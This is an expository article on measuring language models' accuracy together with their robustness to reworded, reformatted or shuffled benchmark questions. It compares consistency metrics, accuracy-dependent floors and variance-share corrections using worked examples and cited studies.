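# Measuring accuracy and robustness together in language model reasoning benchmarks

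## How benchmarks score accuracy and robustness to rewording

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. An evaluator puts each question to a model, marks the responses right or wrong, and reports the percentage that are right. Developers quote these percentages when they release a model, and leaderboards rank models by them, sometimes over gaps of a point or less. But a model can solve a problem in one wording and fail on another that means the same thing, so wording the questions a little differently often changes the percentage noticeably. Quoting the percentages and ranking models by them both assume that it would stay about the same.

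Robustness here means giving the same answer, or an equally correct one, when a question is reworded. There are at least half a dozen ways to measure it, and two models that tie on one measure can score very differently on another.

### From a question to a score

A benchmark is made up of items, each consisting of a question and its reference answer. In an invented example, the question is "A baker puts 6 rolls in each bag and fills 7 bags. She sells 2 bags. How many rolls are left?" and the reference answer is 30.

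Evaluators nearly always insert a benchmark question into a prompt template, a string of text with a slot for the question. The template usually includes an instruction, fixed labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:", and sometimes a few solved examples. Evaluators call a prompt few-shot if it includes examples and zero-shot if it doesn't. On reasoning benchmarks, the model's response normally contains a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text it writes before its answer.

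Next the scorer, a rule or a second model, has to find the answer in that text and mark it. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a harder successor to the widely used 57-subject multiple-choice exam MMLU, has 12,032 questions with up to ten options each. Its scorer is typical. It searches the response for the phrase "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, then for the word "answer" followed by a colon and a letter. If both searches fail, it picks an option at random, so a response that gives the right option in a form neither pattern matches has roughly a one in ten chance of being marked correct. For competition mathematics, where a correct answer can be written in many forms, *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead used another language model to extract the answer.

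The last step is an average. Suppose there are $N$ items and $K$ ways of presenting each of them. Write $c_{ij}=1$ if the model gets item $i$ right in presentation $j$, and $c_{ij}=0$ if it does not. The accuracy under presentation $j$, and the accuracy over all of them, are

$$A_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_{ij},\qquad A=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}A_j .$$

Most published scores are a single $A_j$. A variant of an item is any presentation of it that should leave the correct answer unchanged. For example, the baker's problem can be reworded as "After filling 7 bags with 6 rolls apiece, a baker sells 2 of the bags. How many rolls does she still have?" A model that answers 30 to the first version and 40 to this one, because it subtracted 2 rolls instead of 2 bags, has answered the same question inconsistently.

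That example is invented, but real ones can be more extreme. In *Paraphrase and Solve*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) took a word problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo solve it 40 times in the original wording and 40 times in a paraphrase. The model gave the correct answer, also 40, in 5% of attempts at the original and in every attempt at the paraphrase. Its most common answer to the original was 1.54. Because each wording had 40 repeats (fresh responses to exactly the same prompt), randomness in text generation cannot explain a gap of that size.

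Zhou and colleagues picked that problem because it was dramatic. Over the whole sample, most paraphrases changed the share of correct attempts by 25 percentage points or less, while 11.7% raised it and 13% lowered it by more than that. GPT-3.5-turbo also wrote the paraphrases. They concede in a footnote that these are "quasi-paraphrases", which only approximately preserve the meaning. Some of the losses may come from rewordings that damaged the problem.

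### How the concern grew

Professional prompt writers knew early on that small changes mattered, but systematic measurement came later. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested only changes that clearly preserved a prompt's meaning. They wrote a small grammar of prompt formats that varied the capitalization of labels such as "Passage", the separator after each label, the spacing between fields, and the numbering style for answer options. They then drew ten formats at random for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and ran several models, mostly open ones, on all of them.

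The median gap between the best and the worst format was 7.5 accuracy points. The largest reported gap was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2. Format also affected rankings. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the order reversed by at least two points in another, and in 76% of those reversals both results were statistically significant. These were short-answer tasks and 2023 models, so the effect sizes do not carry over to a current model writing out its reasoning. But if format effects differ from model to model, giving every model the same format still does not make the comparison fair, because the chosen format may suit one of them better.

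In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues varied the wording of instructions rather than the format of prompts, and did so on a much larger scale, using 20 models, 39 tasks, about 5,000 paraphrased instructions and 6.5 million scored responses. In one task, the model must say which of two words is longer. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 4% with the instruction "Compare the length of {word1} and {word2}. Which one is longer?" and 70% when the only change was to put quotation marks around the two words. This pair too comes from a list of extreme cases. More broadly, they compared how different instructions ranked the models on 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases, and found strong agreement on only two of those tasks.

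Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that evaluators should use many prompts and summarize the scores in a way that fits the purpose. A company that will build one fixed instruction into a product can search for the best one, so the relevant figure is the model's highest score across instructions. A developer who wants to describe a model in general should report the mean score.

Wang and colleagues tested models on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro using 24 different but reasonable prompts. On MMLU, the choice of prompt usually moved a model's score by 4 to 5 points, and by 10.98 at most. On MMLU-Pro, it moved scores by about 2 points, and by 3.74 at most. An instability figure therefore describes a model on a given benchmark, and a model can look steadier on another benchmark simply because the questions are different. MMLU-Pro has more options per question, harder questions and fewer faulty ones than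 MMLU, so it is hard to say which of these changes made the scores steadier.

There is still no standard procedure. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft guide to benchmark evaluation, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### Measures that compare averages

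The measure Sclar and colleagues used is the accuracy range, which they call the performance spread:

$$\text{range}=\max_j A_j-\min_j A_j .$$

The range is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst variants. It can only grow as an evaluator tries more variants, so a range over ten formats is a lower bound on the range over all plausible formats, and ranges from studies with different numbers of variants are not comparable. Measuring the range also takes a lot of compute, since in principle every variant must be run on the whole benchmark. Sclar and colleagues reduce the compute by treating the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. Their algorithm tests each format on small batches of items, using half its evaluations to search for the best format and the other half to search for the worst.

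The relative performance drop starts from the benchmark's original wording, with accuracy $A_0$, and asks what fraction of it an altered version loses:

$$\text{drop}_j=\frac{A_0-A_j}{A_0}.$$

A relative drop depends on the starting accuracy, so a fall of eight points is a drop of 10% from 80% but 20% from 40%. Some evaluators report the drop in points instead. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures the fall in points from the clean prompt to the worst prompt in each group of variants, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. It also reports the range, which can differ from the drop. On prompts padded with stray characters such as spaces, quotation marks and line breaks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a drop of 1.87 points and a range of 3.32, because it scored higher on some padded prompts than on the clean ones. For Llama 3.1 8B under paraphrasing, the drop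 was 0.00 and the range 3.23.

A drop in accuracy measures only the harm done by departing from the original wording, which may not be neutral. In a small test by Mizrahi and colleagues on four OpenAI models, the original instructions beat the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases, possibly because the models had seen the published instructions in training. If so, part of the drop comes from the paraphrases being less familiar.

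Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a score that combines peak and average accuracy. They subtract the gap between the maximum and mean accuracy from one, call the result saturation, and multiply it by the maximum. On a rhyming task, the open model Falcon-7B scored 0.74 with its best instruction and 0.17 on average, so its saturation is 0.43 and its combined score is about 0.32. The combined score alone does not distinguish this model from one that scores 0.32 with every instruction.

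### Measures that compare responses item by item

All the measures so far use the averages $A_j$, which can stay the same even when the model's results on individual items change. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *The ICL Consistency Test*, describe a model that gets the same proportion of items right under two equivalent instructions, but on different items. Someone looking only at accuracy would conclude that the model needs to get better at the task, when the problem is that irrelevant changes affect its answers. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) calls the variation among template averages global variance and the variation across templates within a single item local variance.

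To measure the second kind, an evaluator compares responses to the same item. One family of measures compares the answers themselves, whether right or wrong. Write $a_{ij}$ for the answer that the scorer extracts from item $i$ in variant $j$. Pairwise answer consistency is the share of pairs of variants that draw the same answer, averaged over items:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j<k}\mathbf{1}[a_{ij}=a_{ik}].$$

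The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formula is the probability that a model gives the same answer to two randomly picked variants of an item.

Some of that agreement is cheap. If a model answers "yes" to 90% of questions under each of two prompts, and the two sets of answers have nothing to do with each other, they will still agree 82% of the time. Weber and colleagues therefore use Cohen's kappa, a statistic from research on how far human raters agree:

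$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. In the yes-or-no case both are 0.82 and kappa is 0. Among eight LLaMA and Alpaca models, the highest kappa they found for any change of set-up was 0.75. Some of their changes go beyond rewording, though. One replaces the solved examples in the prompt with examples from a different task, which takes away help that the model could legitimately use.

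Strict answer consistency asks for more. It is the share of items that draw one identical answer in every variant:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_{i1}=a_{i2}=\dots=a_{iK}].$$

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) treats this as the traditional measure and checks a new sensitivity score against it. An item fails if even one variant deviates, so adding variants can lower the figure but never raise it.

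Majority-answer share is gentler. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, count how often the most frequent answer to an item occurs and divide by the number of variants. If $n_i(y)$ is the number of variants of item $i$ that draw answer $y$, the average over items is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{K}.$$

The score's lowest possible value is well above zero when there are few variants. With two variants, the score is at least one half, even for a model that changes its answer every time.

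The other family looks only at whether each response is right. Zhuo and colleagues take every pair of variants of an item, compute the absolute difference in score, and average over pairs and then over items. For right-or-wrong marking the result is the probability that two random variants of an item disagree in correctness. One minus that figure is pairwise correctness consistency:

$$1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j<k}\left|c_{ij}-c_{ik}\right| .$$

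They suggest that a disagreement below 0.1 means high robustness, and add that a coding assistant may need to do better than that.

All-variants accuracy is the share of items that the model answers correctly every time:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{K}c_{ij}.$$

All-variants accuracy measures both correctness and consistency across rewordings. Like strict consistency, it can fall but not rise as variants are added, so a score means little unless the number of variants is also reported.

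### Five items in four variants

A small example shows how far these measures can part. Two models each answer five items in four variants, twenty responses in all. Model A gets four items right in every variant and the fifth wrong in every variant. Model B has this record:

| | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | right | right | right | right |
| Item 2 | wrong | right | right | right |
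| Item 3 | right | wrong | right | right |
| Item 4 | right | right | wrong | right |
| Item 5 | right | right | right | wrong |

Both models give 16 correct responses out of 20 and get four of the five items right in each variant, so they get the same score on any measure computed from these averages.

Model A answers every variant correctly on four of the five items, while Model B does so on only one. Each of Model B's other four items has six pairs of variants. In three of those pairs, one response is right and the other wrong, so each item scores 50% on pairwise correctness consistency. The item Model B always gets right scores 100%, which brings its average to 60%. The table below assumes that Model A gives the same wrong answer to every variant of its fifth item.

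| Measure | Compares | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | averages | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy range | averages | 0 | 0 |
| Relative drop, from any variant to any other | averages | 0% | 0% |
| Pairwise answer consistency | answers | 100% | 60% |
| Strict answer consistency | answers | 100% | 20% |
| Majority-answer share | answers | 100% | 80% |
| Pairwise correctness consistency | correctness | 100% | 60% |
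| All-variants accuracy | correctness | 80% | 20% |

If Model A instead gives four different wrong answers to its fifth item, pairwise and strict answer consistency fall to 80%, and majority-answer share falls to 85%. The two correctness measures do not change, because all four answers are still wrong. Wrong answers cannot differ on a two-option question, which has only one wrong option, but they easily differ in open-ended mathematics, as the responses to the GSM8K problem showed.

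Correctness consistency therefore gives full credit for items that a model always gets wrong, so a model that gets every item wrong scores 100%. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* rejects this scoring because such items "are not prompt-robust", and it measures sensitivity only on items that the model solves under at least one template. For the two models above, this leaves four items for Model A and all five for Model B, and pairwise correctness consistency stays at 100% and 60%. The drawback is that each model is then scored on its own set of items. Answer consistency only partly avoids the problem, because a model that picks the same wrong option under every wording of an item still scores 100%. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model is reliable still has to report accuracy alongside answer consistency.

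### What counts as a variant

Every one of these measures assumes that the variants ask the same thing. How safe the assumption is depends on the kind of change.

Format changes are the safest. Capitalizing a label, replacing a colon with a dash or adding a line break could not alter the answer to the baker's problem, and Sclar and colleagues built their grammar to produce only changes of this kind. Spelling mistakes are nearly as safe if the text stays readable. Romanou and colleagues call a change meaning-preserving when it neither alters the expected answer nor removes information that the question needs. A language model judged a sample of every kind of variant, and human annotators checked those most likely to damage the question, such as typos and merged words. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. This criterion does not require the new version to be as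 easy to read, so a garbled question that meets it can still be harder for anyone to answer.

Rewording is less certain to preserve a prompt's meaning, and the risk depends on which part changes. Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased only the instruction, not the item, but their annotators still accepted only 90% of the machine-written paraphrases on one benchmark and about 84% on another. Keeping the rejected paraphrases barely changed how the models ranked. It could still lower a consistency score, because a model that correctly follows a faulty paraphrase looks inconsistent. Rewording the item itself is riskier. If the new version says the baker "sells 2 of them", a careful reader may not know whether to subtract bags or rolls. Romanou and colleagues also raise the opposite concern, that paraphrases written by a language model may be easier for language models because they tend towards standard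 phrasing.

An instruction can also change how much reasoning the model writes down. On MMLU-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 72.6% when it reasoned step by step and 53.5% when it answered directly. If one template asks for only the answer letter and another asks for reasoning, a gap between their scores on the same questions is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording.

Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question doesn't change the task, unless one of them is something like "all of the above" or "both A and B". An option's letter changes when it moves, so evaluators must convert letters back to the options' contents before comparing answers. Kamal and colleagues tested four model families with random sampling turned off and found that option order mattered far more than wording. On questions with a fixed correct answer, the majority-answer share was 0.938 across paraphrases, 0.827 when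 numbers or other symbols replaced the letters, and 0.485 across option orders.

Irrelevant text can be added around a problem or inside it. A persona or an emotional phrase ("this matters a lot to me") around the question leaves the problem unchanged. A superfluous fact inside the problem, such as that the baker also has 5 loaves, keeps the answer at 30 but also requires the solver to notice that the loaves are irrelevant. It is debatable whether this second kind of change leaves the task the same.

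Changing the numbers in a problem makes it a different problem. If the baker fills 9 bags, the answer is 42, so a model that answers 30 to both versions is consistent but gets the new one wrong. Answer consistency is not meaningful here, but an evaluator can still check whether the model answers both versions correctly. This test treats the two problems as samples of one skill, and it needs a separate argument that they are equally hard.

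## How robustness is plotted against accuracy

Evaluators usually compare models on a scatter plot with accuracy on the horizontal axis and a robustness measure on the vertical. Each point is one model, or one model on one dataset. If the points rise to the right, more accurate models also tend to be more robust. If two models have the same accuracy but different robustness, robustness seems to be distinct from accuracy. Neither conclusion is reliable without knowing what data went into each point and how much of the pattern results from the way the two measures are calculated.

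*Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) plots robustness against accuracy for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents and adds them to the prompt. The study tested 11 models on 1,500 factual questions from three datasets, supplying 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages in three different orders. The horizontal axis is the share of correct answers, averaged over all these conditions. The vertical axis is the geometric mean of three robustness scores. One, the no-degradation rate, is how often a model does at least as well on a question with documents as without them. The other two measure whether extra documents make the model do worse and how much its results vary with the order of the documents.

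Larger models were usually more accurate in this plot but not always more robust. Llama 3.1 8B was more robust than the 70-billion-parameter version, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini were more robust than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a similar accuracy. Cao and colleagues trace the Llama result mainly to the no-degradation rate. A question that a model gets wrong without documents always counts as a pass, because adding documents can't make the result worse. For example, if one model knows 30% of the answers without documents, another knows 60%, and each loses a fifth of the answers it knew when documents are added, their no-degradation rates are 94% and 88%. The second model scores lower only because it knew more answers to begin with. The losses can matter a great deal (Mistral Large did worse with documents than without them), but a lower rate doesn't establish that a larger model is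 easier to distract on the questions it knows.

### What each point stands for

Cao and colleagues pooled their three datasets into one point per model. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, instead plotted a separate point for each of nine models on each of six datasets and fitted one line through all 54 points. Average accuracy on a dataset ranged from 45% for graduate-level science questions to 97% for judging whether film reviews are positive, where all nine models scored between 95% and 97%. Much of the horizontal spread therefore comes from the datasets, so the line largely reflects differences between easy and hard datasets.

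A line like that can rise even when the more accurate models are the less consistent ones on every dataset. Here are invented results for three models:

| | Easy dataset: accuracy | Easy dataset: consistency | Hard dataset: accuracy | Hard dataset: consistency | Average accuracy | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 96% | 40% | 80% | 60% | 88% |
| Model 2 | 85% | 94% | 45% | 78% | 65% | 86% |
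| Model 3 | 90% | 92% | 50% | 76% | 70% | 84% |

Within each dataset, consistency falls two points for every five-point rise in accuracy. But the six results plotted together have a correlation of +0.92, because both accuracy and consistency are higher on the easy dataset. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Averaging each model's results over the two datasets gives three points that again lie on a falling line. A pooled line therefore can't rule out that the trend in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' data reverses within datasets, though this example doesn't show that it does.

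Averaging can give a high robustness score to a model that is rarely right. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also reprint results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables that defines robustness as one minus the average gap between a model's best and worst scores on each question. On FinQA, its set of financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B was the most robust of 14 models, with a robustness of 0.63 and an accuracy of 4%. Mixtral 8x22B had a robustness of 0.47 and an accuracy of 28%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had 0.59 and 47%. On an easier set of questions about Wikipedia tables, Llama 3.1 8B had both a higher performance score than Mixtral 8x22B (0.80 against 0.67) and a higher robustness (0.67 against 0.39).

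Averaged over the two datasets, Llama 3.1 8B has a robustness of 0.65 and a performance of 0.42, while Mixtral 8x22B has a robustness of 0.43 and a performance of about 0.48. The averages don't show that a good part of Llama's robustness comes from a dataset where it got nearly everything wrong.

Reporting each dataset separately avoids both problems. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and reported results on their two benchmarks separately. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall reliability score improved moderately on simulated customer service and barely at all on open-ended assistant tasks, a difference that a single pooled curve would have hidden.

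### Why accuracy limits consistency

The 4% model on FinQA scored well because ToRR's measure, like correctness consistency, gives credit for being wrong every time. The size of this effect is easiest to calculate for pairwise correctness consistency.

Let $p$ be the chance that a model gets an item right on a randomly chosen variant. Now choose two variants of the item independently. The model gets the first right and the second wrong with probability $p(1-p)$, and the reverse with the same probability, so the two disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over items, consistency is

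$$C=1-2\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)].$$

Accuracy is the average of $p$, so $A=\mathbb{E}[p]$. The variance of $p$ across items is $\mathrm{Var}(p)=\mathbb{E}[p^2]-A^2$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]=A-\mathbb{E}[p^2]=A(1-A)-\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

A variance cannot be negative, so $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ is at most $A(1-A)$, and therefore

$$C\ge 1-2A(1-A).$$

This floor is U-shaped, falling from 100% at accuracies of 0% and 100% to 50% at an accuracy of 50%. A model with 90% or 10% accuracy has a consistency of at least 82%, however badly rewording affects it. A model is exactly on the floor when every item has the same $p$. At the other extreme, a model that gets each item either always right or always wrong has a consistency of 100% at any accuracy.

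The formula needs a correction when there are few variants. Two independent choices can land on the same variant, which always agrees with itself, but the pairwise measure defined earlier compares only different variants. With $K$ variants, the correction multiplies the disagreement by $K/(K-1)$. Model B in the five-item example has one item with $p=1$ and four with $p=0.75$, so $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ is 0.15 and the uncorrected formula gives a consistency of 70%. Multiplying the disagreement of 0.30 by 4/3 gives 0.40, which matches the 60% consistency in the earlier table. The same correction lowers the floor at 80% accuracy from 68% to about 57%. Model B's four-variant score of 60% would fall below the uncorrected floor, which should be impossible.

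All-variants accuracy has different limits. It cannot exceed accuracy or fall below $1-K(1-A)$, because each wrong response makes at most one item fail. Model B's 20% equals this minimum. A model that gets everything wrong scores 0% on all-variants accuracy but 100% on correctness consistency, so at low accuracy the two measures can show opposite trends for the same models.

### Why answer consistency behaves differently

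Answer consistency can never exceed correctness consistency, because two responses with the same answer also get the same mark. But its floor has another shape, since two wrong answers need not match. With $m$ options, agreement is lowest when the model spreads its wrong answers evenly over the $m-1$ wrong options, and the floor is then

$$A^2+\frac{(1-A)^2}{m-1}.$$

With two options, the floor for answer consistency equals the floor for correctness consistency. With four options, the floor is lowest at an accuracy of 25%, where it is also 25%. In open-ended mathematics, the number of possible wrong answers is almost unlimited, so the floor is close to $A^2$ and rises with accuracy. A model that gets every open-ended item wrong can score anything from about 0% to 100% on answer consistency.

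Suppose a model always picks option 1 on a four-option test whose correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions. Its accuracy is 25%, no better than guessing. Rewording the questions never changes its choice, so its answer consistency and correctness consistency are both 100%, and its point is at the top left of the plot. When the options are shuffled instead, the model still picks the first one, but the content of that option is now random. Over many shuffles, answer consistency drops to 25% and correctness consistency to 62.5%, the lowest possible values at 25% accuracy.

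Ashury-Tahan and colleagues chose a robustness measure based on answers to keep robustness and performance as independent as possible. With this measure, a model doesn't automatically get credit for items it gets wrong in different ways. Robustness and performance are still linked when accuracy is high, because most answers are correct and therefore the same.

### Splitting the variance

Rearranging the equation for $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ gives a measure that takes accuracy into account:

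$$A(1-A)=\mathrm{Var}(p)+\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)].$$

The left side is the variance of a single right-or-wrong mark, picked at random from all items and variants. The first term on the right, the item part, comes from some items being easier for the model than others. The second, the prompt part, comes from the model's success on the same item varying from one variant to another. The prompt share of variance is the prompt part divided by the total:

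$$s=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{A(1-A)}.$$

Models A and B are both 80% accurate, so the total is 0.16 for each. Model A's results never change between variants, so its prompt part and prompt share are both 0. Model B's prompt part is 0.15, which makes its prompt share about 94%. Almost all the variation in Model B's marks comes from how the evaluator presents the items rather than from differences between the items.

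Consistency is $C=1-2sA(1-A)$, where $s$ is the prompt share and $A$ is accuracy. Suppose two models both have a prompt share of 30%. At 60% accuracy, the total variance is 0.24, the prompt part is 0.072, and consistency is 85.6%. At 90% accuracy, the total variance is 0.09, the prompt part is 0.027, and consistency is 94.6%. The second model looks nine points more robust, although prompts account for the same share of the variance in both.

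| Accuracy | Lowest possible consistency | Consistency with a 30% prompt share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.0% | 94.6% |
| 30% | 58.0% | 87.4% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| 60% | 52.0% | 85.6% |
| 70% | 58.0% | 87.4% |
| 80% | 68.0% | 90.4% |
| 90% | 82.0% | 94.6% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 99.4% |

If five models had accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and all had this prompt share, the correlation between accuracy and consistency would be 0.96. For five models between 10% and 50%, the correlation would be equally strong but negative. A high correlation in a plot like this is therefore weak evidence that more accurate models handle rewording better.

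In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues computed the prompt share for eight models. It was roughly half for most open models and over 25% for the commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They collected only one response per prompt, so some of what they count as prompt variance may be sampling noise, and they treat their figures as upper bounds. Separating prompt variance from sampling noise requires repeats of the same prompt.

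Romanou and colleagues add up the variance due to the prompt over six benchmarks, then divide it by the summed total variance. A benchmark on which a model scores 50% has a total variance of 0.25, more than five times that of a benchmark on which it scores 95%. Benchmarks of middling difficulty therefore dominate each model's figure. Averaging the six separate shares would weight the benchmarks equally and could rank the models differently.

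### Correcting the plot for accuracy

The easiest correction is to draw the floor on the plot, so that readers can see how far each point lies above it. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues draw a similar line. They measure strict answer consistency over 24 configurations, and their baseline assumes that each configuration succeeds independently with a probability equal to the model's overall accuracy. At 97% accuracy the baseline is about $0.97^{24}$, or 48%, and at 80% it is below 1%. This baseline is easy to beat because it treats all items as equally hard. Any real benchmark mixes easy and hard items, and that mixture alone raises consistency above the baseline.

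The space above the floor also shrinks towards both ends of the accuracy axis. At 99% accuracy, correctness consistency can only lie between 98% and 100%, so the most fragile possible model scores just two points below a perfectly robust one. The floor is only valid if the horizontal axis shows accuracy averaged over all variants, because accuracy on the original wording can be very different. For example, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43% on Romanou and colleagues' six multiple-choice benchmarks with clean prompts, but 22% with prompts padded with quotation marks.

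Plotting the prompt share instead of consistency puts models of different accuracy on the same scale, because the prompt share is divided by $A(1-A)$. One minus the prompt share is the distance from the floor to the model's consistency, as a fraction of the distance from the floor to 100%. Cohen's kappa makes the same correction for chance agreement, here applied to right-or-wrong marks with a single accuracy for all variants.

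The choice of denominator affects how a consistency score changes with accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and measured outcome consistency as the average of $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is a task's success rate over the repeats. This equals $1-4\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$, so they in effect divide the average variance within a task by 0.25, the largest variance a right-or-wrong mark can have, rather than by $A(1-A)$, the total variance at accuracy $A$. Outcome consistency therefore has a U-shaped floor, $(2A-1)^2$, although they present their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. If variation between repeats accounted for 30% of the total variance at every accuracy, outcome consistency would rise from about 71% at 60% accuracy to 89% at 90%. Their finding that it stays low even in recent models still holds, because above 50% accuracy this effect pushes the score up as models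 improve.

The prompt share is undefined at exactly 0% or 100% accuracy, where it is zero divided by zero, and close to those extremes a single item can change it greatly. For example, a model might be tested on 100 items in ten variants each, always get 95 of the items right, and miss one variant of each of the other five. Its accuracy would be 99.5% and its prompt share about 90%. If one of the 95 had a wrong reference answer, so that the scorer marked every response to it wrong, accuracy would fall to 98.5% and the prompt share to about 30%. Pairwise correctness consistency would be 99% in both cases.

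The prompt share also depends on how much the items vary in difficulty. If all the items in a benchmark are about equally hard for a model, the item part of the variance is small and the same number of flips makes up a larger share. Romanou and colleagues found prompt shares above one half on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and lower shares on the other four benchmarks. They suggest that many models have reached similar competence on MMLU and GPQA, so robustness now distinguishes them. The formula can't be used to confirm this, because it computes both parts of the variance within each model before adding them up, which leaves out the differences between models.

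A third method comes from image recognition. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared classifiers on the standard test for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on new photographs gathered in other ways. They give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the new one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is better on the new photographs but loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To separate the two effects, they fitted a line through 78 ordinary models, predicting accuracy on the new test from accuracy on the standard one. Effective robustness is the distance of a model from this prediction:

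$$\rho=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}),$$

where $\beta$ is the fitted relation. For one set of new photographs, the line fitted almost perfectly. Most techniques that researchers had proposed for robustness left models close to it, and the main exception was training on larger and more varied data. Even that didn't always help. One network trained on 300 million images came out 0.23 points below the line.

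Later work found the same linear pattern across many more datasets, architectures and training methods. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) summarizes one such study, by Miller and colleagues in 2021, but also fits separate lines for models trained on different image collections. A model's effective robustness therefore depends on which models define the line. This is a problem for language models, because their developers often do not disclose their training data. If every model in the reference group is fragile, an equally fragile new model scores zero, which looks like ordinary performance.

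A model can also rise above the line while becoming less accurate. On small changes between video frames, classifiers trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among models of one common design, those with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the changed frames than the version without it. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the change in accuracy.

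Taori and colleagues fitted their line on a logit scale, which *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) writes as $\ln(x)-\ln(1-x)$ for an accuracy $x$. The logit has no finite value at 0% or 100%, and near them it magnifies small differences. On a 200-item benchmark, one more correct item moves a model about 35 times as far at 99% accuracy as at 50%. Even on this scale, a single line did not fit the results on a set of photographs that its makers had chosen because one classifier got them wrong. Models weaker than that classifier scored near chance and stronger ones improved steeply, so Taori and colleagues had to fit two lines that meet at a bend.

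A straight line also fits badly when the vertical axis is correctness consistency, because the arithmetic produces a curve. For the five models with equal prompt shares at accuracies from 50% to 90%, the two end models lie 1.2 points above the best straight line and the middle one lies 1.2 points below it. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that the models differ in robustness. If the vertical axis is accuracy on reworded items, the curve is less of a problem, but the method then compares only averages. Models A and B both score 80% on every variant, so they have the same effective robustness.

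## The view that robustness needs its own score

Models A and B both give the right answer 80% of the time, but a company would have to use them differently. It could try each of its questions on Model A once and know which answers to trust. One correct answer from Model B is a poor guide to whether it will answer the same question correctly in another wording, because it fails four of the five items in one wording out of four. This difference is the main reason some evaluators want benchmarks to report robustness alongside accuracy.

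In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), of NVIDIA, argue that robustness needs its own score. Developers usually publish one accuracy figure per dataset, often from a prompt they tuned to raise it, but users write their own prompts and can ask for the solution to a mathematics problem in hundreds of ways. Average accuracy can also stay the same while the answers to individual questions change, and models with similar accuracy can differ in how often their answers change. The researchers add that, of two equally accurate models, the one that repeats its mistakes is "arguably preferable".

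This last claim is debatable. A developer can find a repeated mistake in testing and work around it. But a user who asks a factual question twice and gets the same wrong answer has no warning, whereas a user who gets two different answers can tell that at least one is wrong.

### The argument from deployment

Much of the recent interest in robustness comes from people who want to run models without supervision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) argues that for many automated, urgent or critical tasks, people can use a language model only if they are highly confident that it will succeed every time. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that small error rates compound over the steps of a task. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and errors are independent, a task of 23 steps is more likely to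 fail than to succeed.

Some of these concerns don't require a second score. If the only worry is that users phrase their questions differently, averaging accuracy over many realistic prompts is enough. That average is the chance that a random user with a random question gets the right answer, and a consistency score adds nothing to it. The compounding argument is mostly a case for higher accuracy. At 99% accuracy per step, a task can have up to 68 steps and still be more likely to succeed than fail.

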